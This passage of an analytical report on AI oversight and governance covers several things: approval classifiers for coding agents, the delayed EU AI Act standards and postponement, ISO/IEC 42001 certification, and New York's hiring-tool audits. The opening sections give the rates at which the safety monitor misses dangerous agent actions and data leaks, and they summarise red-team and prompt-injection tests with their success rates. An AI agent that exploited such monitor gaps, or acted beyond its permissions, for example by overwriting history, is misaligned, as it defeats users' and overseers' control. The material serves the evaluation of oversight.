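| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

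In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer whether the user agreed, which the user could answer immediately.

### Evidence from later tests

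The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did in Anthropic's coding study. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed only 6 that a tester had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same study, and any classifier can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

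Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Another model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, and without those rates readers can't tell from the published percentages which mode is safer overall. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode ones.

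Outside companies tested how well the classifier resisted attack. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, made artificial attacks on it and recommended improvements. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned this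 test of its competitor, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

### Whether fewer requests weaken oversight

Approval requests could be more useful if there were fewer of them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that need review, and two are dangerous. With manual approval, the developer gets a request for every action. If the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, there is about a 75% chance that both get through.

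Suppose the developer sees only the actions the classifier flags. At the original error rates, these would be about four harmless actions and, on average, 1.7 dangerous ones. More than a quarter of the requests would be worth rejecting, so the developer would have a good reason to read them. The remaining 0.3 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

This arrangement keeps more human review than auto mode, because auto mode usually returns a blocked action to the agent instead of asking the developer. Returning the action to the agent saves more time, and Anthropic benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. Auto mode is still a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every check.

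Switching to auto mode could increase the risk for careful reviewers. Someone who misses 5% of dangerous actions when reviewing by hand would let through perhaps 17% with auto mode. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A shared classifier also repeats the same mistake for every user, whereas a hundred developers reviewing by hand would probably not all miss the same command.

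Whether a classifier can replace human approval also depends on what the approval is for. A classifier seems to catch dangerous commands better than a typical user does, though nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. But even a perfect classifier is no substitute if the purpose is to have a person decide. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can still make real decisions when an agent presents a whole task. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another method, and a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

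## The EU AI Act and the technical standards that arrived late

The EU's AI Act sets several duties, including human oversight, for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The postponement also lets some systems stay outside the Act well past the new dates.

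### How a standard gains legal weight

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry into AI standards. The AI Act follows this design. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission's guidance lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation.

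The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose two companies sell similar software for ranking job applicants. One keeps records according to a cited standard and the other uses its own method. An inspector who doubts the first company's records has to show that they fall short of the law, while the second company has to persuade the inspector that its method is good enough. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) stresses that a company that follows a standard must still comply with the law. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, and a vague annex weakens the presumption.

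A company can meet the duties without a harmonised standard, though this usually costs more. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. It told the inquiry that it had no plans to do so at that stage but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Quality management, from Article 17 to EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to have a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must set out who is responsible for them. The Article doesn't specify how often to test or how many people to assign.

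JTC 21 could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because the Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. The committee wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which sets requirements for a quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The provider's quality management system should specify who checks whether an update has made the applicant-ranking software reject more older people, who can withdraw the update and who contacts the authorities. An inspector can check whether those procedures exist and whether staff followed them. The procedures don't settle how large a difference between age groups is acceptable.

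Bisconti and Galisai argue that no general AI standard can set such a threshold for every sector. A miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify methods and records, and that separate standards set the limits for each sector. EN 18286 is therefore mainly a process-based standard in Schiff's sense, and a company could follow it carefully and still sell a poor product. The standards on accuracy, data and oversight are supposed to bring the requirements closer to the product, but none was ready when EN 18286 came out.

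Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. On 23 July, the British standards body BSI announced its edition in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) and said it provided presumption of conformity. That presumption did not exist until the Official Journal cited the standard 12 weeks later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The mistake probably did little harm, since the duty had not started, but it shows how easily buyers can confuse a published standard with a cited one.

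### Two missed deadlines

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, records most of the main dates:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
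| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures and aim to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

At the time of that update, CEN and CENELEC had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, and the Commission had cited it. The rest were still in development.

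The emergency measures changed who wrote the drafts and how they could be approved. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry for comments from national bodies and other interested parties. If the result was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote that normally follows, and the committee would address the comments in the next version.

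CEN and CENELEC presented this as an exceptional, temporary way to balance speed with inclusiveness. But the standard may be published unchanged even if a trade union or small company has a valid objection to one clause, and the Commission could then cite that text. The objection might improve a second version, but companies would already have built their procedures around the first.

EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, seems to have had a formal vote, which the standards seller iTeh Standards lists as closing on 11 June 2026. It therefore doesn't show how well skipping that vote works.

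The timetable remains tight. CEN and CENELEC said in October 2025 that the public enquiry on EN 18286 would start within weeks, and the Commission cited the standard about a year later. If other standards take as long, their enquiries would have to start by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Companies would then have almost no time to apply them. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a negative enquiry or an unfavourable review by the Commission would use up the time saved.

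### Why the drafting ran late

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, says the standards are late because the work is complex, resources are limited and an unusually large and diverse committee has to reach consensus. He adds that the Act calls for standards in areas that have no established practice.

Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI standards are difficult to write. A standard normally describes a test that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, and its performance may fall sharply when the data changes slightly. If one laboratory measures 91% accuracy and another 88%, for example, the standard needs a rule for deciding whether those results agree. Developers also update their models frequently, so the standard must specify which changes require a new test.

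The novelty of AI explains part of the delay, but CEN has also been slow with much simpler subjects. According to Smith, the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment also had to wait until 2025 for harmonised standards on some cybersecurity duties. CEN would probably have struggled to meet the AI Act's deadline even if the subject had been familiar.

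The Commission's first deadline was also unrealistic. It allowed 23 months for all the standards, although a single ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The first request covered a law that was still only proposed, according to the Commission's later request, and JTC 21 had only about nine months between publication of the final Act and the deadline. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it still found problems with their scope, their structure and how they fitted together.

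The consensus rules probably added to the delay. CEN and CENELEC responded by having a smaller group finish the drafts, which suggests that agreeing on text was a large part of the problem. A shortage of experts could also have contributed, because the people who attend meetings and write drafts often have another job, and public money for standards work doesn't necessarily free them from it.

Lobbying explains the postponement of the law better than it explains the late standards. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked the EU to pause the main duties for two years. By then CEN and CENELEC had missed the first deadline for the standards. A company could also have slowed the drafting by repeatedly raising objections in the committee, but this would look much like ordinary technical disagreement. Outsiders have little chance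 of telling the difference because the committee's minutes are confidential.

### Who sat on the committee

Critics of JTC 21 say industry has too much influence over it, so the claim that standards writers work without the people who do the job fits the committee poorly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and require consultants to name their clients.

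In its reply, the Commission conceded that it had no official figures on whom the experts represented and could see only which national standards body had appointed each one. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint. Suppose a committee has 100 experts: 45 company employees, 25 independents, and 30 people from civil society, public authorities and universities. The last two groups, which are the Commission's categories, make up 55%. If 10 of the independents get most of their income from AI companies, people with a financial tie to industry also make up 55%. The Commission's reply doesn't give the number of independents or the number of experts who answered the questionnaire. A head count also can't show who wrote the text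 or whose objections changed it.

There is better evidence that other interests played a real part in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group that developed EN 18286. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A trade union representative leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group ECOS participates much less in technical discussions. EU grants support all four organisations, but they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

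Companies that build AI therefore helped write these standards, as did several groups that represent people affected by it. Some leading AI developers may still have been largely absent from standards bodies, as Roberts and Ziosi found. Even experienced committee members couldn't draw on established practice where none existed. JTC 21's main difficulty is closer to that of the network planners of the 1980s, who had to specify things before anyone had much experience of them.

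The Commission rejected the proposal that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest, so they would keep out companies that sell AI systems and know how they work. That is a good reason not to exclude such companies, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs each expert, which a committee could publish while still letting everyone take part.

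In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. The Commission had argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Following a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, it accepted that it must disclose harmonised standards once the Official Journal has cited them. By that reasoning, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October, though retailers still sell copies.

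### What the EU postponed, and what it changed

The EU changed the AI Act's dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the regulation, the EU says that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start.

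| Type of high-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain other EU laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates. Under the final version, companies have a more certain start date but are less sure how to meet the duties.

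The European Parliament and the member states' governments changed the law by the normal procedure, so under the earlier test the delay is lawful postponement rather than bypass. It would become bypass if most providers still sold high-risk systems without adequate quality management after December 2027 and nothing else protected people. The high-risk duties will not protect an applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027, but discrimination and data-protection laws will still apply.

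The Omnibus postponed only some of the Act's rules. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images take effect on 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus changes what some of the duties cover, as well as when they start. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the routes by which AI in a product becomes high-risk. A system meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not count as performing a safety function, and the provider determines what the system is meant for. This prevents trivial features from becoming high-risk, but also gives providers a reason to describe a system's purpose narrowly. Machinery now follows a separate route, in which the Commission must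 add AI requirements to the existing machinery rules by August 2028.

### Two identical systems, two days apart

Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The EU often gives existing products such an exemption because redesigning them all at once would be costly.

Suppose two companies sell identical software for ranking job applicants. One launches on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties start, and the other on 3 December.

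| Event | Launched 1 December 2027 | Launched 3 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private employer starts using it | No high-risk duties | Duties apply from the first day |
| The provider fixes a minor fault in 2028 | Still no high-risk duties | Duties continue |
| The provider redesigns the ranking method in 2029 | Duties start if the change is significant | Duties continue |
| The provider sells a version intended for public authorities | The provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 | Duties apply from the first day |

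Either product could pose the same risk to an applicant, but the Act would require only the second provider to have a quality management system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) calls the position of public authorities unclear, but the Omnibus explicitly states the 2030 date. The private employer's system has no such final date.

The meaning of "significant" could cause disputes. The Act's introductory text equates it with a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its original assessment. A system launched before the duties started may never have had such an assessment. It may also be unclear whether copies sold to new customers years later count as the same system. If they do, the provider could keep selling the exempt product as long as it avoids significant changes.

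The Omnibus widened this exemption. The original Article 111(2) set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The new version links it to the start of the high-risk duties, which in practice delays it by 16 months for recruitment software and by two years for AI in products. Recruitment software launched in March 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the old rule, but now it may never have to unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities.

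How much this matters depends on how often providers redesign their products. Suppose, for illustration, that providers launch 1,600 such systems during the extra 16 months and significantly redesign half of the remaining exempt ones each year. After three years, 200 would still be exempt. If they redesigned only a tenth each year, about 1,170 would be. AI products change quickly, so many exemptions may not last long. But a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the product safer.

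A company that launches early to gain the exemption is using a rule the legislators wrote, so its system is out of scope. If it later makes a significant change and pretends it is minor, it violates the Act. If most providers did this, it would count as a bypass.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk standards were not designed for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to, among other things, document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

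By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on these duties. It refers companies instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, civil society and others. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show how they comply, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity.

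The experts started work in autumn 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act. Their subject was at least as new as JTC 21's, so the comparison supports the view that the consensus procedure caused much of the delay to the standards. The chairs could settle a disagreement by choosing a wording, without a vote by national bodies. The comparison is imperfect because the code leaves more detail to companies than does a standard that laboratories and inspectors have to apply.

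Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by the summer of 2026, but that number says nothing about support for this one.)

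Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't bypass the Act, because the Act's duties still apply to Meta and it can show in another way that it meets them. Signing doesn't prove compliance, since a company can sign and then neglect its promises.

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The office can request information, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

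Companies have needed more explanation even with the code. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. In October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered an interpretation of the commitment and a checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. A provider has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must describe these responsibilities in its safety framework and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

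The AI Office can easily check whether a company has named these people, but not whether the person who owns a risk could stop the company from releasing a profitable model, which may not become clear until someone tries.

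## Certification and audit without a matching change in practice

Private auditors who certify AI companies face a similar limit. They can confirm that a company has named someone responsible for a risk, but in a visit of a few days they may never see that person overrule a product team. AI companies are still getting certified because customers ask for it. Most evidence on whether certification changes how a company works comes from older standards for environmental and quality management. The closest test in AI is a New York City law on hiring tools.

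### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to run a management system for its AI work. The company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, an American think tank. An annex lists controls on matters such as data, testing and information for users. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* counts 38 of them. A company can leave some out, but it must record which ones and justify the choice.

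Suppose a bank has a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages. In its risk assessment, the bank identifies wrong advice about repayments as a danger, so it requires each new version to answer 95% of a set of test questions correctly and puts a manager in charge of checking. The auditor first reads the documents that set this out. On a second visit, she picks several recent releases, asks for their test results and interviews the manager. If one version was released with a score of 91% and nobody can explain why, she records a nonconformity. If it is serious, the bank has to correct it before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

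The auditor doesn't test the chatbot herself. The bank chose the 95% figure itself, and another bank could choose 80%, defend its choice and get the same certificate. CEPA likewise points out that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that the OECD economist Luis Aranda told a 2026 conference that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certifier DQS, acknowledges that the certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act either. EN 18286 serves that purpose for quality management.

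Certificates also differ in scope. CEPA lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders, but notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. AWS's first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four services. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and lists IBM's Granite models as a later case. Customers of a certified supplier still have to check whether the certificate covers the product on offer.

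### Who checks the auditors

ISO leaves audits and certification to private certification bodies, which are paid by the companies they audit. In accreditation, a separate organisation confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, for example, cites the company's accreditation by Accredia, the Italian accreditation body. Britain's national accreditation service gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI in January 2026.

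Certification bodies for every kind of management system work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, including requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits. AWS and Anthropic were certified before then, so their auditors worked without the finished AI rules, though the audits may still have been thorough.

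Accrediting auditors does not change who pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in an experiment published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A lenient auditor of AI systems would be harder to catch. A second auditor can measure smoke from the same chimney, but may reasonably disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough.

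### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules and structures because outsiders expect them to. When a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep it on paper and let staff carry on largely as before, which is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan added that such organisations try to avoid close inspection, which could expose the gap between their rules and their practice. An outside audit should make decoupling harder, but the auditor mostly sees records that the organisation itself has produced.

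If the manager signs every test report but has no power to delay a release, the bank has decoupled its rule from its practice. Suppose instead that she does hold back each version until it reaches 95%, but the test contains no questions from people who are behind on their payments. The bank is following its procedure, but the customers most at risk still get bad advice. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell treated this kind of gap as a second form of decoupling, between means and ends. A stricter auditor could discover that the manager has no power to delay a release, but fixing the second problem requires adding the missing questions to the test.

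The earlier test for bypass also gives different results for the two situations. If most certified companies had powerless managers and nothing else protected customers, those companies would be bypassing the standard they claim to follow. A bank with a poor set of questions might meet the standard in full, like the university's users whose new passwords were easy to guess.

The adoption rule from the section on NAT helps to explain why a company might do the minimum. Suppose a certificate brings in business worth 10, a thorough management system costs 8 and a minimal one costs 3. If both pass the audit, the thorough company gains 2 and the minimal one gains 7. If auditors reject minimal systems with probability p, the minimal system is still the better choice when

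10(1 − p) − 3 > 10 − 8, or p < 0.5

Auditors would have to catch half of the minimal systems before a thorough system became worthwhile for the company. If a thorough system also saves the company 3 units by preventing faulty releases, auditors need to catch only a fifth. These figures are invented, but they show that a certificate can attract both companies that want to manage risk better and companies that only want the certificate.

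### Environmental certificates and legal compliance

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It requires a facility to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems, but it sets no limit on emissions. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) cites an estimate that setting up the system and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

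Potoski and Prakash measured how long each of about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act spent in breach of government regulations. They estimated that certified facilities complied better than they would have without certification. They suggest that the audit discourages managers from knowingly breaking the law, and that the management system helps facilities that break it out of ignorance. They had no direct evidence for either explanation, but the first fits what Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no outside audits at the time, were improving more slowly than non-members.

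Certified companies can look better even when certification does nothing, because companies choose whether to apply. Suppose there are 200 plants. Half are well run and spend 4% of the time in breach of the rules, and half are badly run and spend 12%. The certificate has no effect on either, but well-run plants apply more often:

| | Certified | Not certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-run plants | 60 | 40 |
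| Badly run plants | 20 | 80 |
| Average time in breach | 6% | 9.3% |

A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the certificate cut breaches by about a third. The comparison can also be biased against the certificate, if plants in trouble with regulators seek certificates to repair their reputations.

Potoski and Prakash anticipated this problem. They accounted for each facility's compliance history and used statistical methods meant to separate the decision to join from the effects of joining. This makes their result much stronger than a simple comparison, but it can't rule out every alternative. If a new manager reorganises a plant and also applies for a certificate, the certificate may be credited with improvements the manager made. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they again found that members on average polluted less and complied better.

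A 2011 study by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann looked at how well certified facilities had put ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, into practice. As a group, certified facilities had no significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented the standard well did perform better. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), the poor implementers had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems, and their results were not significantly different from those of uncertified facilities. A survey of all American certificate holders, *Why do standardized ISO 14001 environmental management systems lead to heterogeneous environmental outcomes?*, found that facilities varied greatly in how they implemented the standard.

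These findings conflict less with Potoski and Prakash's than they seem to. Regulatory compliance differs from environmental performance, since a plant can keep its permits in order without emitting less. A mixture of good and poor implementers can also hide an effect. If half of the certified facilities cut emissions by 8% and the other half change nothing, the average cut is 4%, which a modest sample might not distinguish from chance. Self-selection is also a problem in the 2011 study, because facilities that implement a standard carefully may be careful about everything else.

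The certificate therefore seems to improve the average facility's legal compliance, but a buyer can't use it to identify the facilities that did little, because they passed an audit too.

### Quality certificates, survival and injuries

ISO 9001 applies the same approach to quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster.

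The effect on safety was much smaller. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. This is unsurprising for a standard about product quality, and it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a well-organised company is also a safe one. The large difference in survival may also exaggerate the standard's effect, because a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for a certificate, and researchers can match companies only on what the records contain.

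*The financial impact of ISO 9000 certification in the US*, a 2005 working paper, found that certified firms' financial performance improved abnormally after certification. The timing and size of the improvement depended on which firms the researchers chose for comparison, but by the third year it was significant whichever group they used. A study of AI certificates that reported only one comparison would therefore deserve less confidence.

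### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some AI hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants that a tool is in use. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.7. American employers try to stay above 0.8, the rule of thumb that one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought would be illegal to build into a British standard. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7, keep using the tool and still comply, though it may face a discrimination case under another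 law.

The audits may not be comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor, or a future standard, to determine how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers also have considerable control over whether the law covers them. It applies when a tool's score or ranking is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 therefore needs an audit, while one whose recruiters treat the same software's score as a minor consideration does not. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, describes keeping managers in the predominant role as a proper way to stay outside the law. On paper, this is out of scope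 under the test for bypass. If the recruiters in practice reject whoever the software ranks lowest, the law does apply, but an outsider has little chance of finding out.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested what an applicant could discover. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

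It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues warn against this, and they coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations, whose legal consequences differ:

| Possible explanation | Likely position under the law |
| --- | --- |
| The employer uses no such tool | No duty |
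| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Violation, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Depends on how staff use the tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Violation, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it | Violation |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | The notice complies; the audit must still be public |
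| It has published the documents where few people would look | Possibly compliant |

Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The share of covered employers that met the duty to publish could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267, to 100%, if it covered only those 14. The study can't narrow this range because nobody outside the companies knows how many use a tool that the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law. Counting published audits would not capture this effect on practice.

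The published audits probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor ratio could help an applicant sue. A year of daily fines for one violation comes to at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a poor result may find it cheaper to break the publication rule than to follow it.

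The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates and was taken only a few months after the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every published audit and had found 116 by early November 2024. This shows that publication continued beyond the first few employers, but the number of employers the law covers is still unknown, so the larger count doesn't give a compliance rate either.

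### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer used. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own checks. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The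 Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

The 17 instances are stronger evidence of non-compliance than the missing reports in the Cornell study, because officials reviewed particular companies. But they are only potential violations, and a single company could account for more than one. The figure also can't be applied to all New York employers without knowing how the 32 companies were chosen. The comparison is better evidence about the department's enforcement, since the department examined the same companies and missed nearly everything the state's auditors noticed. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

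A public register of hiring software would help more than further searches of company websites. If every employer had to declare which software it uses and why it considers that software in or out of scope, inspectors could check a sample of the explanations and better judge whether a missing audit is a violation.

### What would show that an AI certificate changes practice

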